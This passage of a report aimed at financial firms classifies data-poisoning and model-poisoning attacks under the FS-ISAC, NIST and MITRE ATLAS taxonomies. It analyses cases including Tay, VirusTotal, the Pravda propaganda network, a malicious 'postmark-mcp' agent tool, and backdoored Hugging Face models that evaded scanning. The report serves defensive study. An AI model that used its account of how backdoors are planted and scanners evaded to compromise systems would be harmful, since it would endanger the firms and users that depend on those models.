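The next three are model poisoning, mostly through false updates in federated learning. The remaining eleven are evasion (four), prompt injection (four) and deepfakes that defeat identity checks (three).

The two taxonomies work well together because FS-ISAC's attack types describe the effect and S1 to S3 describe the method. The ring's attack would be "subpopulation poisoning, S3". An employee who flips labels to make the whole model unreliable would be carrying out an "availability attack, S1".

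FS-ISAC defines model poisoning as a change to a trained model. This doesn't quite fit a bank that sends false updates while a shared model is still being trained, a case that S4 to S6 fit better. In one S6 attack, a firm supplied customer details for a shared credit model but couldn't see the labels. Its backdoor worked in over 90% of cases on two loan datasets, and the model continued to perform well on ordinary inputs.

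Even with the subtypes, a firm still needs to check the facts of an attack. One of the two S2 examples is an attack on a forecasting model that has already been trained. The attacker edits the recent values that the model takes as input, so the attack is evasion, although Zeng and colleagues list it as data poisoning.

Their survey also reports an experiment on insurance claims in which Kure and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, cutting the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%. Similar rates of flipping did far less harm to the image classifiers discussed earlier.

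The difference may arise because fraud is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent and the attacker swaps labels between 250 fraudulent claims and 250 honest ones. Only 5% of all labels are then wrong, but half of the "fraud" labels are. A bank should therefore calculate the poisoning rate for each class as well as for the whole dataset.

Slow poisoning may be harder to notice. In another experiment, which used artificial data, an attacker added a few malicious samples at each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.21% at round five, 0.73% at round ten and 30% at round fifteen. An alarm set at 1% would not have gone off by round ten. Comparing each new model with a fixed, trusted version, as well as last month's, would make a gradual decline easier to see.

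Zeng and colleagues give instance-level poisoning a "very high" priority, while FS-ISAC rates it "low" or "medium". The ratings aren't directly comparable because FS-ISAC was rating language models. The higher rating also rests partly on experiments with images and artificial data, so it doesn't measure a bank's own risk, though it does give the bank a reason to test its model.

### What has aged

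When FS-ISAC (2024) announced the taxonomy and five related papers, the chair of its AI working group called them "point-in-time guidance". Several references are now out of date:

- **OWASP:** Training data poisoning was LLM03, but the 2025 list has "Data and Model Poisoning" at LLM04. FS-ISAC uses LLM04 for denial of service, so a record needs the year as well as the number.
- **NIST:** FS-ISAC notes that NIST lists targeted poisoning under predictive AI. The 2025 edition lists it under generative AI too.
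- **ATLAS:** AML.T0020 is still the right number, but MITRE has widened its definition.

The "low" rating for outside providers' models is also dated. The taxonomy came out before the 250-document experiment and the finding that some poisoning survives later training. Both results make it harder to assume that the size of a provider's training set protects its customers, though neither shows that criminals have poisoned a bank's chatbot.

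In FS-ISAC's *Financial Services and AI*, an overview of the series, the working group promises updates, but no new edition of the taxonomy seems to have appeared. The 2025 paper on data governance still refers readers to the 2024 version for details of threats. FS-ISAC (2025) announced another paper in March 2025 that helps firms plan how to adopt AI.

FS-ISAC's more recent guidance focuses on frontier AI, the most capable new models. Its AI risk page now opens with a section on them, and its *Sector Risk Advisory* (19 April 2026) responds to models that can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* sets out twelve actions. None mentions data poisoning, but some would help against it, such as waiting before adopting new open-source models, keeping an inventory of AI providers and monitoring AI systems for drift.

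Financial firms also have a newer set of controls based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is broader than NIST's taxonomy of attacks. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the set turns the framework's general principles into control objectives that firms can adapt to their size. A bank can use these objectives to look for gaps in its controls, but it still needs an attack taxonomy to classify an attack on its fraud model.

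## Recorded incidents classified in all three taxonomies

A bank that has classified a fraud under FS-ISAC's scheme can use the table to compare it with incidents coded under NIST or ATLAS. The table lists the nearest equivalents and omits the prefix "NISTAML" from the NIST identifiers.

| Attack | NIST | ATLAS | FS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, attacker controls the labels | .01, .013 | AML.T0020 | Availability attack |
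| Untargeted, clean labels | .01, .012 (predictive) or .01, .013 (generative) | AML.T0020 | Availability attack; no entry for clean labels |
| Targeted at particular inputs | .02, .024 | AML.T0020 | Targeted poisoning |
| Targeted at a group of similar inputs | No clean match; .02, .024 is nearest | AML.T0020 | Subpopulation poisoning |
| Backdoor, attacker controls the labels | .02, .023 | AML.T0020, plus AML.T0043.004 once someone uses the trigger | Backdoor poisoning |
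| Backdoor, clean labels | .02, .021 (predictive) or .02, .023 (generative) | As above | Backdoor poisoning; no entry for clean labels |
| Poisoning by removing samples | No clean match; code by effect | AML.T0020 | Data removal, plus the attack type |
| Poisoning that makes a model leak its training data | No clean match; .03, .037 is nearest | AML.T0020 | No clean match; privacy leakage is nearest |
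| Model poisoning | .011, .026 or .051 | AML.T0018.000 | Model poisoning |

Translating a code from one taxonomy to another often loses information. For example, an analyst who has only FS-ISAC's category "backdoor poisoning" must find out who controlled the labels before choosing between .021 and .023. Organisations that share incident reports should therefore include a plain description of the attack along with the codes.

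### Tay

MITRE dates the attack on Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, to 23 March 2016 and attributes it to users of 4chan, an anonymous message board. They coordinated to send Tay racist and offensive tweets, and it began sending similar ones to other people. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours of launch and apologised.

Those events are well established, but how much Tay learned is less clear. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that repeated whatever a user typed, and MITRE says the attackers used it to skew Tay's dataset. A repeated tweet isn't evidence of learning, because a program with fixed parameters could also produce it. MITRE also reports that Tay used abusive language unprompted with innocent users, as one would expect if the abuse had changed the model. MITRE doesn't say how many tweets of each kind there were.

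Someone with Microsoft's logs could try to separate any offensive tweets Tay had learned to write from those it repeated on request. They could find an offensive tweet to a person who hadn't used the repeat function or raised the subject, and replay the conversation to a copy of Tay saved before its launch. If the copy consistently answered politely, the attackers' messages had probably changed the model. Ten such tweets among a thousand repeated ones would be enough to call the attack data poisoning, though its effect would have been small.

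The answer also depends on whether Tay stored users' phrases and reused them in later conversations. If it did, those phrases were part of the model, like the stored examples in a nearest-neighbour classifier, and repeating them to someone else would count as learning.

According to MITRE's account, the attack on Tay was probably data poisoning, and the tweets Tay repeated on command were a separate abuse of a built-in function. The attack best fits the untargeted family because the attackers wanted Tay to be offensive in general and didn't need a trigger. Another analyst might call it targeted, in the word's other sense, because the attackers wanted a particular kind of output.

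The NIST code is .02, .013, for an integrity attack that neither relies on a trigger nor targets a chosen request. The code .01, .013 is also arguable because the service became unavailable, but Microsoft chose to take it offline. MITRE's chain starts with ordinary use of the product (AML.T0047), moves through the data supply chain (AML.T0010.002) and training data poisoning (AML.T0020), and ends with the erosion of the model's integrity (AML.T0031).

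FS-ISAC's nearest entry is an availability attack on fine-tuning data, although it defines availability attacks by a fall in accuracy, which is hard to measure in small talk. FS-ISAC also has a separate category for toxicity, but it attributes toxicity to biased pre-training data, which would leave out the attackers. If Tay only repeated what people typed, the poisoning codes don't apply. Direct prompt injection (.04, .018) would then be the nearest match, though an awkward one, because the users were giving a command that Microsoft had provided.

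### VirusTotal

MITRE dates the VirusTotal case to 2020. In its account, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples of it within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, which records when a program was built. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one original file into many variants.

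MITRE writes in its summary that the variants didn't always run, but in its list of steps that most of them wouldn't run. Several antivirus vendors still classified them as the ransomware.

The uploads and the vendors' labels are the best-supported part of the case. MITRE also says the variants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to identify this ransomware, but it cites no sources, names no affected model and gives no error rates. It lists the attacker as unknown. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt antivirus models, or may only have been testing which variants the vendors would detect. If it was a test, the damage to the dataset would be accidental contamination, so the evidence supports "suspected data poisoning" at most.

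An invented example shows how the harm could arise. Suppose a vendor has 200 genuine samples of the ransomware and collects 800 variants. The variants then make up

800 ÷ (200 + 800) = 80%

of the samples with that label. A model might learn to recognise what the variants have in common, such as their compile time, and become worse at recognising working ransomware. The same similarity would help a defender, who could group near-identical files and keep only a few from each group.

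The NIST identifier .012, clean-label poisoning, fits this case well because the vendors assigned the labels. NIST also lists it under both availability and integrity for predictive AI, so an analyst can use it without knowing the uploader's goal. If evidence showed that the uploader wanted this one ransomware family to escape detection, the code would become .02, .024, with .012 kept as a note about the labels.

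Two analysts could still disagree about the labels and the ATLAS technique. The uploader didn't control the labels, which meets NIST's criterion, but a human expert might reject the label "ransomware" because a file that can't run can't lock anyone's files. MITRE uses AML.T0020 for the technique, but AML.T0059, which covers damage to a dataset, is the safer choice if nobody can show that a model trained on the variants. Under FS-ISAC, "subpopulation poisoning" would fit an attack on one ransomware family, but "attack type unknown" fits the evidence.

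### Gmail's spam filter

The spam filter among the real cases listed by Vassilev and colleagues is Gmail's, which attackers tried to corrupt on a large scale. MITRE has no case study of these attempts, so there is no ATLAS chain to check. (ATLAS does include an attack on an email filter made by ProofPoint, but that was evasion. Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to write emails that the real one would let through.)

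An attempt is not evidence that the filter became worse, so "attempted data poisoning" is a better entry than "data poisoning" unless Google or someone else can show that the filter's decisions changed.

The code depends on how the attackers tried to influence the filter. If they only sent emails and left recipients or Google to label them, it was a clean-label attack. If they opened their own accounts and marked their spam as "not spam", it was label flipping.

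The classification also depends on the spammers' goal. Spammers normally want to get their own messages through the filter, which makes this a targeted attack on a group of emails. NIST codes it as .02, .024, and FS-ISAC calls it subpopulation poisoning. If they wanted to make the filter useless for everyone, it would be an availability attack, which NIST codes as .01, .013 with false labels or .01, .012 without them. AML.T0020 covers all of these attacks, and an analyst who doesn't know the method or goal should assign only that code.

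Large numbers of false reports may matter less than how the attackers distribute them. Suppose users mark a million emails as "not spam" in a day and attackers add 10,000 false reports, about 1% of the new total. If those reports all concern one campaign that 500 real users have marked as spam, the attackers supply 95% of the feedback on it:

10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 500) = 95%

Limiting how much any group of related accounts can influence the filter would help more than watching the daily total.

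### Recent cases

ATLAS has no training-data poisoning incident from 2025 or 2026, but several recent incidents look similar to poisoning. A case in the news is a closer match. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

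If the study is right about the network's purpose, this is at least attempted manipulation of AI models. But chatbots often cite web pages they retrieved with a search tool, so the citations don't show that the network's articles changed what any model had learned. The same articles could also be in the training data, and retrieval and training need different codes.

| Route | NIST | ATLAS | FS-ISAC |
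|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot retrieves the article when someone asks a question | .02, .015 | AML.T0066, with AML.T0070 if the article enters a retrieval store | No clean match |
| The developer trains on the article | .02, .024 | AML.T0010.002, AML.T0020 | Pre-training data poisoning, targeted |

The first row doesn't exactly match any FS-ISAC category because FS-ISAC's definition of indirect prompt injection requires a malicious prompt, and a propaganda article may contain only false claims. An investigator could test the second route by asking the model about those claims with its search tool switched off, then comparing its answers with those of a model trained without the network's pages. Other websites that repeat the same claims might also cause a difference, so the comparison has to remove those too.

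The evidence so far better supports retrieval as the explanation. An analyst who treats the whole campaign as an attempt to poison training data could still record AML.T0020, provided they mark the entry "attempted".

The Postmark incident of September 2025 has "poisoned" in its ATLAS title but involved no model training. An impostor published "postmark-mcp", a tool that let AI agents send email through the email delivery service Postmark. The first versions were harmless. Once the tool had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the impostor released a version that secretly copied every email to an address they controlled.

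The MITRE ATLAS technique AML.T0110, tool poisoning, fits this incident well, and FS-ISAC would classify it under plug-in vulnerabilities in the supply chain. NIST treats ordinary malicious plugins as a conventional cybersecurity problem, so the NIST entry should read "no matching identifier". Some analysts might add NISTAML.05, the supply chain category, because the tool came from a third party, but that wouldn't be a reason to count the case as a poisoning attack.

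In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, whose files contained malware that gave an attacker control of the victim's computer. The attackers had apparently damaged the files on purpose so that the malware ran before loading failed, which kept the site's scanner from detecting it. ATLAS classifies this as embedded malware (AML.T0018.002). It can also count as model poisoning under NIST's definition and FS-ISAC's broad one, because both include malicious code from a supplier, even though nobody needed to alter what the models had learned.

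The table gives the best-supported codes for all six cases.

| Case | Data poisoning? | Family | NIST | ATLAS | FS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Probably, to an unknown extent | Untargeted | .02, .013 | AML.T0020 | Availability attack (nearest) |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Suspected | Unknown | .012 | AML.T0020, or AML.T0059 if no model trained on the files | Attack type unknown |
| Gmail | Attempted | Probably targeted at a group | .02, .024 | AML.T0020 | Subpopulation poisoning |
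| Pravda network | Not shown; retrieval is more likely | None unless a model trained on it | .02, .015 | AML.T0066 | No clean match |
| Postmark, 2025 | No | None | No match | AML.T0110 | Plug-in vulnerability |
| Malware in models on Hugging Face, 2025 | No | None | .05, .051 | AML.T0018.002 | Model poisoning |

### How often poisoning happens

Confirmed cases of data poisoning are rare. MITRE marks 50 of the 68 case studies in ATLAS version 2026.07 as exercises and 18 as incidents. Judging by their descriptions, only two of the 18 incidents, Tay and VirusTotal, involve poisoned training data. Neither account establishes all three of the attacker's intent, the poisoned samples and the resulting change in the model.

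MITRE can still label the technique "Realized". The label requires only that a real attacker has used it, so two cases in ten years are enough.

Vassilev and colleagues say such attacks are difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The operators of Tay and Gmail gave the public some of that control by training on users' messages or email, and antivirus vendors do the same when they train on uploaded files. A company that trains a model once a year on records only its staff can edit is much harder to attack from outside.

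The laboratory results show only how much poisoned material must be in the training set for an attack to work. ExecutiveGov overstates the 250-document experiment when it says attackers "need only to post 250 poisoned documents online" to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Based on the estimate from Graf and colleagues given earlier, an attacker might have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a web dataset.

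News reports disagree about how likely developers are to catch such documents. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* says a few hundred files can easily escape detection because training sets are so large and varied. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* says AI companies filter, clean and review their data, and that the narrower datasets of hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more attractive targets. Both points are reasonable, because filters catch gibberish more easily than plausible articles.

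Training data is sometimes easy to access. In 2020, a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a face recognition company, let anyone register an account and reach a private code repository, which held keys to cloud storage containing 70,000 video samples. A security researcher found the mistake. MITRE notes that someone with access to the training data could have caused any misclassification they wanted, but it doesn't report that anyone did.

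Attackers may also have easier ways to make money than poisoning. One man collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits partly by wearing the same wig in a fake driving licence photo and a selfie, which fooled ID.me's identity check. Two people in China used manipulated video to get past a tax office's face recognition system, in a fraud worth $77 million. Both cases are evasion attacks. ATLAS records no comparable profit from poisoned training data, so it is plausible that criminals seldom use poisoning.

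But the number of known cases can't establish how many attacks there have been. Suppose attackers poison 200 training sets. Say 40% of the attacks change a model, victims notice a quarter of those changes, investigators trace half of what victims notice to the data, and one victim in five publishes the result:

200 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2

These percentages are invented, but they show that two public cases could come from hundreds of attacks, or from only two that both happened to become public.

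The missing cases are probably harder to notice than the recorded ones. Tay's offensive tweets were public, and the VirusTotal uploads caused a visible rise in reports. A targeted attack on one company's bids might cause a single lost email, which the victim would probably blame on an ordinary filtering error. A backdoor might do nothing until someone used the trigger. The absence of a confirmed backdoor in ATLAS's incidents therefore does not show that untargeted attacks are the most common kind.

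Counts can be too high as well. TechRadar describes activists who upload corrupted information hoping future models will learn from it, and artists who use Nightshade for a similar reason. Counting every such upload would make attempted poisoning look common, even if developers filtered out nearly all of it. Searching the news for "poisoning" also returns attacks on agents' stored notes. In ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that the people demonstrating this technique are mainly researchers and that attackers don't yet use it widely.

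A company can't work out its own risk from so few public cases. It can list the ways outsiders could add to or edit its training data, and plant harmless samples to test whether they reach the model. It should also keep a dated copy of each training set and the model trained on it, because without them an investigator may be unable to show whether suspicious data changed the model.
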